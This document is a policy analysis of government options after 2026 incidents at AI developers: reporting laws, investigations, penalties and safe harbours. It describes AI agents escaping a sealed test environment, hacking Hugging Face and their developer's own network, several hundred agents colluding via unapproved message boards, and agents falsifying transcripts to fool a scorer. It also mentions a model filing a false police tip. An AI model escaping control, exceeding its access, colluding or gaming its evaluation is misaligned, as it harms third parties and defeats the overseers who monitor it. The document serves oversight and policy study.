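# Government responses to serious safety incidents at frontier AI developers

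## The incidents of 2026 and the choices they put to governments

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. When one of its models or safeguards fails seriously, a government can demand a report, investigate, restrict or fine the company, publish what it learns, order an audit, or help the company recover. The choice also affects the evaluators, journalists, researchers, investors and customers who try to judge how safe a developer is. The government's response can give them better evidence or persuade them that someone else has already checked.

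Until mid-2026, few real cases existed to inform these choices. Then, within about three months, several developers disclosed that models under test had gained access to other people's computers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company reported that an AI agent system had carried out an intrusion, from start to finish, into part of its production systems, the machines that run the live service. An agent is a model that takes long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. The company's logs held more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It told law enforcement,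 but did not know whose model was responsible.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own. It had been testing several of them for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and another was a more capable research model that it never planned to release. The models got out of the test environment and went to Hugging Face for material that would help them pass the test.

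OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, but the people leading that response did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen. By 11 July agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers, eventually on dozens of them. They took limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. From 13 to 19 July they also got into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alarm finally went off on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging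 Face*, reports that on 17 July, before making that connection, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety lab Redwood Research, examined the episode at OpenAI's invitation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages when they should have been working alone, and about 700 that joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

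The measurable damage was modest. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and it lost mostly research time because it locked away the research model and delayed its largest training runs. The case was serious because of the failure of control. OpenAI attacked another company for days and found out only after the victim had gone public. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which seems fair.

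### What came out afterwards

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own past hacking tests on 23 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. In the worst case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 real systems ran harmful software that the model had published. Anthropic and an outside testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open while telling the models that they had none, so the models mostly assumed that real targets were part of the exercise. When the report came out, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither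 had noticed the intrusion.

The next disclosures concerned OpenAI, which had written in late July that it knew of no other activity on the scale of the Hugging Face case. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's technology had gained unauthorised access to a government website for health statistics on 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that on 25 September OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities, and that its review would take months. Most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research. Its models had also visited sites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but these visits were among the milder incidents, as OpenAI found only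 the use of public information.

Anthropic followed on 9 October by disclosing another batch of incidents. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes one from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had set to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody acted on it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that, according to police, Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and notified them on 7 October, a delay they called "unacceptable".

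In nearly all of these cases, the developer discovered the event weeks or months later by searching old records. This limits what prompt-reporting rules can do, because a duty that starts when a company becomes aware of an event does not shorten the delay before it finds out.

### Some terms

A *serious safety incident* is an event in which a developer's model or safeguards fail in a way that causes major harm or shows a real risk of it. The Hugging Face intrusion meets this definition, but the Philadelphia tip alone does not. A harder case arose in September, when outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been posting on a little-used German wiki and working around the moderators who deleted their pages. OpenAI had not disclosed this, although Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers saw signs that its staff knew. Nobody was hurt and nobody's data leaked. The Next Web's *OpenAI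 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode fits none of the reporting categories in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. But agents also found an unapproved place to talk to each other before the July attack, so a definition that requires actual harm will miss useful warnings.

*Outside scrutiny* means inquiry into a developer by people who neither work for it nor regulate it. In September, for example, while OpenAI was reviewing its own logs, the AI research lab Transluce searched data on the open web and found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state sites, though it could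 not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

A *public audit* is an examination of a company that a government orders or conducts, and whose results it publishes at least in part. In the standard example, the US Federal Reserve estimated in 2009 how much each of the country's 19 largest bank groups would lose in a deeper recession, and published the results for each one. OpenAI invited the METR and Redwood inquiry, set its scope and could redact non-public information. No government was involved, so it was not a public audit. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pressed OpenAI about the inquiry, saying that the company may have limited it by releasing data on only a single week.

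A *support measure* is government help that lowers a company's losses or raises its capacity after a failure. In 2008 the US Treasury bought shares in banks to rebuild their capital. For an AI developer the equivalent might be a cap on its liability to victims, a grant of computing power, or government engineers who help rebuild its test systems.

### Who can do what

In the United States, the powers are spread among bodies that mostly rely on general law. The European Union has a dedicated statute, the AI Act, and gives most of the work to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

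| Response | Aim | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports | Learn of failures early and warn others | States such as California, by statute; the White House, by demand | AI Office and national authorities |
| Investigate | Establish what happened and who was at fault | Congress, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | AI Office |
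| Restrict or punish | Stop a danger; deter the next one | Federal agencies, state attorneys general, courts | Commission, which can demand that a company withdraw a model, and can fine it |
| Publish | Let outsiders judge and protect themselves | Any investigating body, Congress most freely | Commission |
| Audit | Check whether safeguards work now | Agencies by agreement or contract; prosecutors through settlements | AI Office, which can appoint outside experts |
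| Support | Limit the damage and keep useful capacity | Congress for money, agencies for technical help | Member states, under the Commission's state-aid rules |

American officials had used several of these options by the autumn. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it. After Anthropic's October report, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit that oversees AI development. The European Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging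 Face attack.

Restriction is the bluntest of the tools, and the US government had already used it once that year, though not after an incident of this kind. In June it cited national security and ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the new model Claude Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions an "AI Kill Switch Act" proposed after the summer's hacks.

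An executive order of June 2026 instructed the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting AI-assisted computer crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecution would be difficult, however, because the main federal hacking statute depends on whether a person meant to gain access, and OpenAI says no human directed the attack. A prosecutor would have to build a case on what the company's staff knew and ignored.

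These aims also conflict. A company that expects a fine for every incident has a reason not to search 141,006 old test runs. Publication helps customers and researchers, but a detailed report on a break-in can also help the next intruder, and some of the organisations that Claude had affected asked Anthropic not to name them. Support keeps a company's engineers working on repairs, but it also leads its managers to expect that someone else will bear part of the loss, which tempts them to take more risk. Economists call this temptation *moral hazard*.

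### Why finance is the usual comparison

People who think about this problem tend to compare AI developers to banks. The comparison is useful because governments have long examined, rescued and published reports on companies whose failures hurt other people, most often banks.

Like banks, AI developers carry risks that outsiders cannot see. A depositor cannot inspect a bank's loans, and a customer of OpenAI cannot inspect its internal tests. Hugging Face had thousands of logged events and still could not tell whose model had broken in. In banking, this is the basic argument for official examinations, because the supervisor can demand to see the books and then tell everyone else what is in them.

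But a bank's managers usually know more about its loans than outsiders do, so an examiner can get the information by asking for it. OpenAI did not have the information in July, so an audit on 15 July that relied on the company's own view of its tests would have reported nothing wrong at Hugging Face. The records also need checking, because the agents being tested, and not only dishonest staff, can falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, to fool the test's automated scorer.

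Failures in both banking and AI also harm third parties. A bank failure hurts depositors, borrowers who lose their credit, and often taxpayers. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and the organisations that Claude broke into had not agreed to be targets. The usual argument for regulating either business is that a company will spend too little on preventing damage if it does not have to pay for all of it.

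The third resemblance, sudden loss of confidence, is weaker. Depositors can withdraw their money at once, but a bank cannot quickly sell its loans at full price. Each depositor therefore has reason to withdraw if others might, and a rumour can make a sound bank fail. Customers of an AI developer have no such reason to rush, because if half of them leave, the other half still have a working product. Investors are a likelier source of trouble, since a developer that spends far more than it earns needs them to keep funding it. Suspicion can also spread between companies. In the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, several competitors disclosed incidents of their own. Still, much of the argument for rescuing banks quickly, and for publishing reassuring numbers about them, depends on the danger of a run, so anyone applying it to AI developers has to explain what the equivalent of a run would be.

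The largest difference is in measurement. Suppose a bank holds $100 of loans, $8 of which its shareholders funded. A supervisor estimates that a severe recession would wipe out $5 of the loans, leaving the shareholders with $3. If the rules require $4, the bank is $1 short. The estimate may be badly wrong, but everyone knows what the supervisor is estimating, and anyone can compare one bank with another.

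There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Only six of the 141,006 runs covered by Anthropic's July findings went wrong, or about one in 23,500, but those six gave Claude unauthorised access to three organisations. Someone who counts victims might rate the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as fairly close, while someone who counts participating agents, or weighs the skill needed to get past the defences, would rate OpenAI's as far worse. Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the model's conduct matches what its makers intend, because it had told the models that they could not reach the internet. That may well be right, but it is also the interpretation that suits Anthropic, and outsiders have no accepted measure for checking it.

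The lack of a unit also affects the remedy. A bank that is $1 short can raise $1 from investors, or from the government if investors refuse, and everyone can then see that it has filled the gap. Money would help a developer pay for better monitoring and better-sealed test systems, but no amount of government money could make a model stop when it reaches a system it should not enter.

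## How governments learn of an incident

A government cannot investigate a failure or help to repair it until somebody reports it. In July, the report of a break-in came from the victim, Hugging Face, not from the developer. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to report incidents, but only the Californian and European laws applied at the time of the break-in.

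### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. These companies must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
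2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, evading the control of its developer or user, or helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction.

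SB 53 sets a very high threshold for mandatory reporting. A developer must tell the state about a theft of model weights only if someone is hurt as a result, even if the model is the most capable in the world. The law uses a wider definition for whistleblowing employees, which also covers thefts of weights that cause loss of property.

New York and Illinois copied California's four triggers almost word for word. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

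| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Trigger | The four above | Same | Same | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
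| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Same | Same | Timeline, harm, chain of events, model's role, root cause, fixes |
| Open to records requests | No | No | No | No |
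| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeats | $1m, then $3m for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Every frontier developer has a duty to report, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars and had no revenue would have to report, but the state could not fine it under these clauses if it didn't.

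California has other ways of finding out. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can also report incidents. Employees whose job is to manage these risks can go to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate if they reasonably believe that its conduct poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. That protection probably would not have covered someone at OpenAI who was merely uneasy in late May about agents reaching the internet.

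The European duty comes from Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must follow their first report with updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report them. The three states' reporting sections do not require companies to search for incidents.

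*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has already happened, so it excludes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes events that could have caused harm. The agents' first unauthorised access to the internet would probably count under the wider definition.

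It is also unclear when the EU AI Act applies to a model that is still in testing. The Act excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. In October a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico, which quotes the official, expects companies to challenge this interpretation in court. Even if the Commission wins, the official's wording seems to exclude an escape that has not yet affected anyone in Europe.

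### The fourth trigger and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it did not meet the first three of California's reporting triggers. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the fourth trigger to what was public in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

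The first requirement is that the model use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deceiving OpenAI. But they may only have been using every available means to finish the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they had done. The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later found strengthen the case for deception. OpenAI could still reply that cheating a scorer is different from keeping its staff from learning of an escape.

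The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it. The attack took place during a test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a sealed environment, not to find out whether the agents would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition.

The last condition is the hardest, because the deception must happen in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Autonomous hacking ability raises the potential stakes, but so do most improvements in AI. There is also a reasonable case that the condition was met. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped the developer's control, which are two of the three kinds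 of conduct that SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk. A court could decide that roughly 700 agents breaking into a company together demonstrated the increased risk.

I doubt a company's lawyers would volunteer that reading, though. The developer makes the first judgement, often within days, and can stay silent if it is right that just one condition is unmet. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because regulators need reports to work out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous. Anthropic's three break-ins fit the trigger even less well, since Claude mostly mistook the real targets for part of the exercise.

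A report might not have helped much. In California, OpenAI could have filed one with only the date, a sentence or two on why the incident qualified, a short description and a note that the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena note that such a report would leave out how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, whether earlier incidents should have warned the company, and how long it took to notice.

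Fuller incident reports would also help show whether an escape was due mainly to the model's behavior or to a weak barrier. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) calculates the chance that an agent escapes on a given attempt by multiplying the chance that it tries by the chance that the barrier fails. Suppose one model tries to get out on 1% of attempts and always succeeds, while another tries on 50% and succeeds on 2% of those. Both escape on 1% of attempts, but the second model is much more worrying, while the first mostly needs a better barrier. A regulator needs a record of blocked attempts as well as successful ones to tell these cases apart. Bouke audited 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found that in 20 of them the environment had allowed the agent's action to take effect. Five of the reports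 did not cover whether the agent stopped.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill in Congress with lower reporting triggers, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception by a model against its developer, or loss of control of a model, even if no harm resulted. The bill's only other trigger would require harm. The Hugging Face attack would very likely count as loss of control, although the bill does not define the term, and OpenAI might have had to report the first escape in May.

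The bill has its own weaknesses. It requires about as little information in reports as California does, unless the Commerce Department adds requirements by regulation, and it gives the department no power to demand documents if a report is incomplete. It would also override the reporting rules in the three state laws. Requiring a federal report for every escape would give developers a strong reason to prevent escapes, but they might inadvertently train models to escape only when nobody is watching.

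### How long it took

A reporting deadline would have saved little time in the 2026 cases, as their dates make clear.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's break-ins during hacking tests | From April | Late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's access to an Australian health statistics site | 18 June | By September | September, from the Australian prime minister |
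| Hugging Face | By 11 July, after warning signs in late May | 20 July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October (police), 9 October (public) |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and nine more to tell the police. The tip falls far below the reporting thresholds in the state laws. If those laws had applied, New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened the 81-day delay by six days, and California's 15-day deadline would not have shortened it.

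Reporting deadlines depend on when a company "knows" of an incident, which can be unclear when several teams are involved. In July, for example, OpenAI's security staff missed the significance of what another team had seen in May. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay it by never making a formal finding. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about whose knowledge counts.

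Automated monitoring will also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study that found people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of failures in generative AI cloud services.

The European Commission has had the same trouble even with a reporting duty in force. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, a Portuguese news report, she also thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission had just asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe.

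Semafor reported in October that the White House task force was also planning a reporting protocol. It could cover incidents that state laws don't require companies to report, but unless Congress passes a law to back it, the White House could not fine a company just for failing to report.

### Who gets to read the reports

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests, reasoning that details could endanger public safety or hamper the response to an incident. California can share the reports with the governor, the legislature, federal officials and other state agencies, but CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, reports that what the company calls trade secrets may be removed first. The public gets a yearly summary of anonymous, aggregated information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029.

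With so few companies at the frontier, I doubt these summaries will tell outsiders much. They will either be too general to use or let readers guess which company they describe. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders learned far more from the victim's statement and from what OpenAI chose to publish than they would have from a report that complied with SB 53. Arnold and Llerena note that much of the early analysis came from academics, bloggers and employees of rival companies working from public facts.

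Secrecy does have one large advantage, which is that it makes reporting cheaper.

### Whether reporting pays

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company R, in lost customers, legal bills and awkward questions. If it hides the incident, someone else finds out with probability p, and the company then pays R plus a fine F. Hiding therefore costs p(R + F) on average, and the company is better off reporting when

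R ≤ p(R + F), which is the same as F ≥ R(1 − p)/p.

If reporting costs $50 million and there is a one in five chance of exposure, the fine must be at least $200 million to make reporting the cheaper option. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so a company would have to believe it had a 98% chance of getting caught before reporting became cheaper. With the $3 million maximum that New York and Illinois set for repeat violations, the figure is 94%. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover is 3%, or $300 million, so reporting would be cheaper at any chance of exposure above about 14%. These are maximum fines, so the real incentives to report are probably weaker everywhere.

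The alternative is to make reporting cheaper. If a company that reports promptly loses $10 million instead of $50 million, hiding also costs it an expected $10 million (a fifth of $50 million), so reporting is at least as good without an extra fine. Confidentiality can lower the cost further. If a confidential filing costs the company only $250,000, a $1 million fine is enough to make filing worthwhile at the same one in five chance of being caught, so California's small fine may be adequate for reports that stay private.

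I think the model's biggest gap is that it assumes the company already knows about the incident. A company that has not looked has nothing to report, and usually no duty to break. If someone else exposes the incident, the company pays the $50 million but no fine for hiding it, so not looking costs an expected $10 million. Looking costs the same $10 million, because the company then has to report what it finds, plus the cost of the search. Raising the fine for concealment does not change this. To get companies to search, a government must reduce the cost of reporting further or require them to search, as the European Code does. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with risk assessments: if a company must share any assessment it makes, but the law sets no minimum, it has a reason to make fewer.

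Anthropic searched its 141,006 test runs in July, so fines are clearly not the only thing that matters. OpenAI's announcement had just made everyone more likely to look for incidents, which raises p. Anthropic may also have cared about the people affected or its reputation for safety, which the formula leaves out.

The odds of exposure vary a lot between incidents. Hugging Face detected its intruder and went public within days. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without much risk. A reporting law most needs to capture incidents that the affected organisations don't notice, but the threat of a fine is weakest for those incidents.

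### Safe harbours and the aviation example

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from a penalty if they meet specified conditions, such as reporting promptly. None of the three state laws offers developers one for doing so. Wilson Sonsini uses the term for an option in these laws to follow an equivalent federal standard instead. In the EU, the Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm network act legal cautions in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

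The US government began collecting reports of near misses in aviation after a crash in 1974. In December of that year, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach chart. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started collecting the reports in 1975 and handed the job to NASA a year later, because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

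The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports and removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reports a violation within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent, did not involve an accident or a crime, and did not show that the pilot is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no other violation on record in the previous five years. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules.

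The main objection to this kind of immunity is that it protects careless people as well as unlucky ones, and ASRS often shields people who broke a rule by accident because they were careless. The limits on immunity reduce this problem but don't remove it, and the FAA thinks hearing about the mistakes is worth letting some carelessness go unpunished. That seems right to me for near misses, where nobody has a claim for damages and information is the main thing to gain.

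Similar limits would have sorted the 2026 cases fairly sensibly. OpenAI could have reported the agents' first escapes in May without fear of a penalty. It would have had no protection for the July attack, which had a victim, and if it had ignored its own earlier warning, that would have been another reason to deny protection. Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which would be just inside a ten-day limit.

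The five-year condition is harder to copy. A pilot makes a limited number of flights, while a developer may run hundreds of thousands of tests, so one adverse finding would end the developer's protection for years and leave it no reason to report minor problems. A better rule might deny protection only when a company repeats a failure it had already found and not fixed.

Who receives a report can also affect how much people disclose. The FAA found that pilots talked more freely to an agency that could not punish them. Illinois law, by contrast, requires developers to send their incident reports to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for penalties under that law.

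## Investigations, emergency orders and penalties

An incident report gives officials a date and a short description, and someone then has to find out what happened. Most investigations follow the same steps, whether into a plane crash or a runaway AI agent. Investigators preserve the evidence, get access to it, work out the causes and recommend changes, and someone later checks whether the changes were made. The best-documented example in AI is the inquiry that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. No government took part, so the inquiry is a reasonable test of how far an investigation can get when it relies on a company's goodwill.

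### The inquiry at OpenAI

Most of the evidence was in logs. OpenAI had transcripts of what each agent reasoned and did, and on 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its own models, it copied the message board the agents had used to communicate. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were unlikely to have altered the message board in any way that mattered. But most of the transcripts lacked small pieces of activity, partly because the agents' workspaces had reset, and none gave the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

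OpenAI had also locked away the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. This was a sensible precaution, but it left the inquiry with records of what the model had done and no way to run it again under different conditions.

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

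1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI meant to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh and set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later, which left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using since May and most of their break-in to OpenAI's own network.

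Access improved as the inquiry went on. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out in their drafts that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any investigator who depends on a company's selection of documents could use a check like this to estimate how much is missing.

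The three investigators had six days to review some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They caught Sol making errors and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on Sol. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them, though they saw no specific case. They thought a human with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but no human team could have done the work in the time available.

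Even so, the access produced findings that nobody could have reached from outside. The investigators established that agents had recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined it anyway because they thought it would help the group. They also read the agents' reasoning about falsifying their records. In every case they read, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, not human staff, a finding relevant to the deception condition in California's reporting law.

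The inquiry only partly established the causes. On the seventh question, it found that the test had contributed. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task demands, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. But the investigators had no mandate to ask how training had produced agents that behave like this, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The inquiry therefore did not cover the last two steps, recommending changes and following them up. OpenAI published its own account of those matters on the same day, and the investigators had not seen it beforehand.

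### How independent it was

OpenAI had the right to redact the published report, and it also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, and the investigators paraphrased others. As a safeguard, they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the text noted it.

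METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that these pressures affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions and thought that the exercise set an excellent precedent.

Critics replied that nobody would call such an inquiry independent in any other industry. OpenAI set the dates and could veto questions, cut text, and decline to invite the same investigators back. It also got credit for allowing the inquiry. Some of these critics praised the investigators and objected only to the terms.

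The critics are most persuasive about what the inquiry left out. The investigators had a large body of evidence on the agents' behaviour and had tested how complete it was. But the inquiry's scope excluded why nobody acted on the warnings in May and whether the safeguards had been adequate, the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI's managers. A company will rarely volunteer to answer such questions, so somebody needs the power to require answers.

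### What governments can compel

On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

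The FTC tells businesses that these demands can require documents, testimony, physical objects, written reports and answers to questions, and that recipients must swear their responses are complete. A recipient can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw a demand. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court, as it did with Match, the owner of the dating site OkCupid. A judge ordered Match to hand over documents it had withheld.

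The weak point is that this power is for investigating unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer told customers that its test systems were sealed when it knew they were not, that could be deceptive. An attack on another company by a model that no customer could buy fits less easily. The FTC would probably have to argue that the developer's carelessness was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Even if the FTC won, it usually could not fine a company for a first offence under this general rule. It would get an order, often lasting 20 years, and could fine the company for breaking it.

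The public may also learn very little, since FTC investigations are generally not public, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. This one became known through press reports, which the agency then confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). If the FTC closes the case without suing, outsiders might never see the documents.

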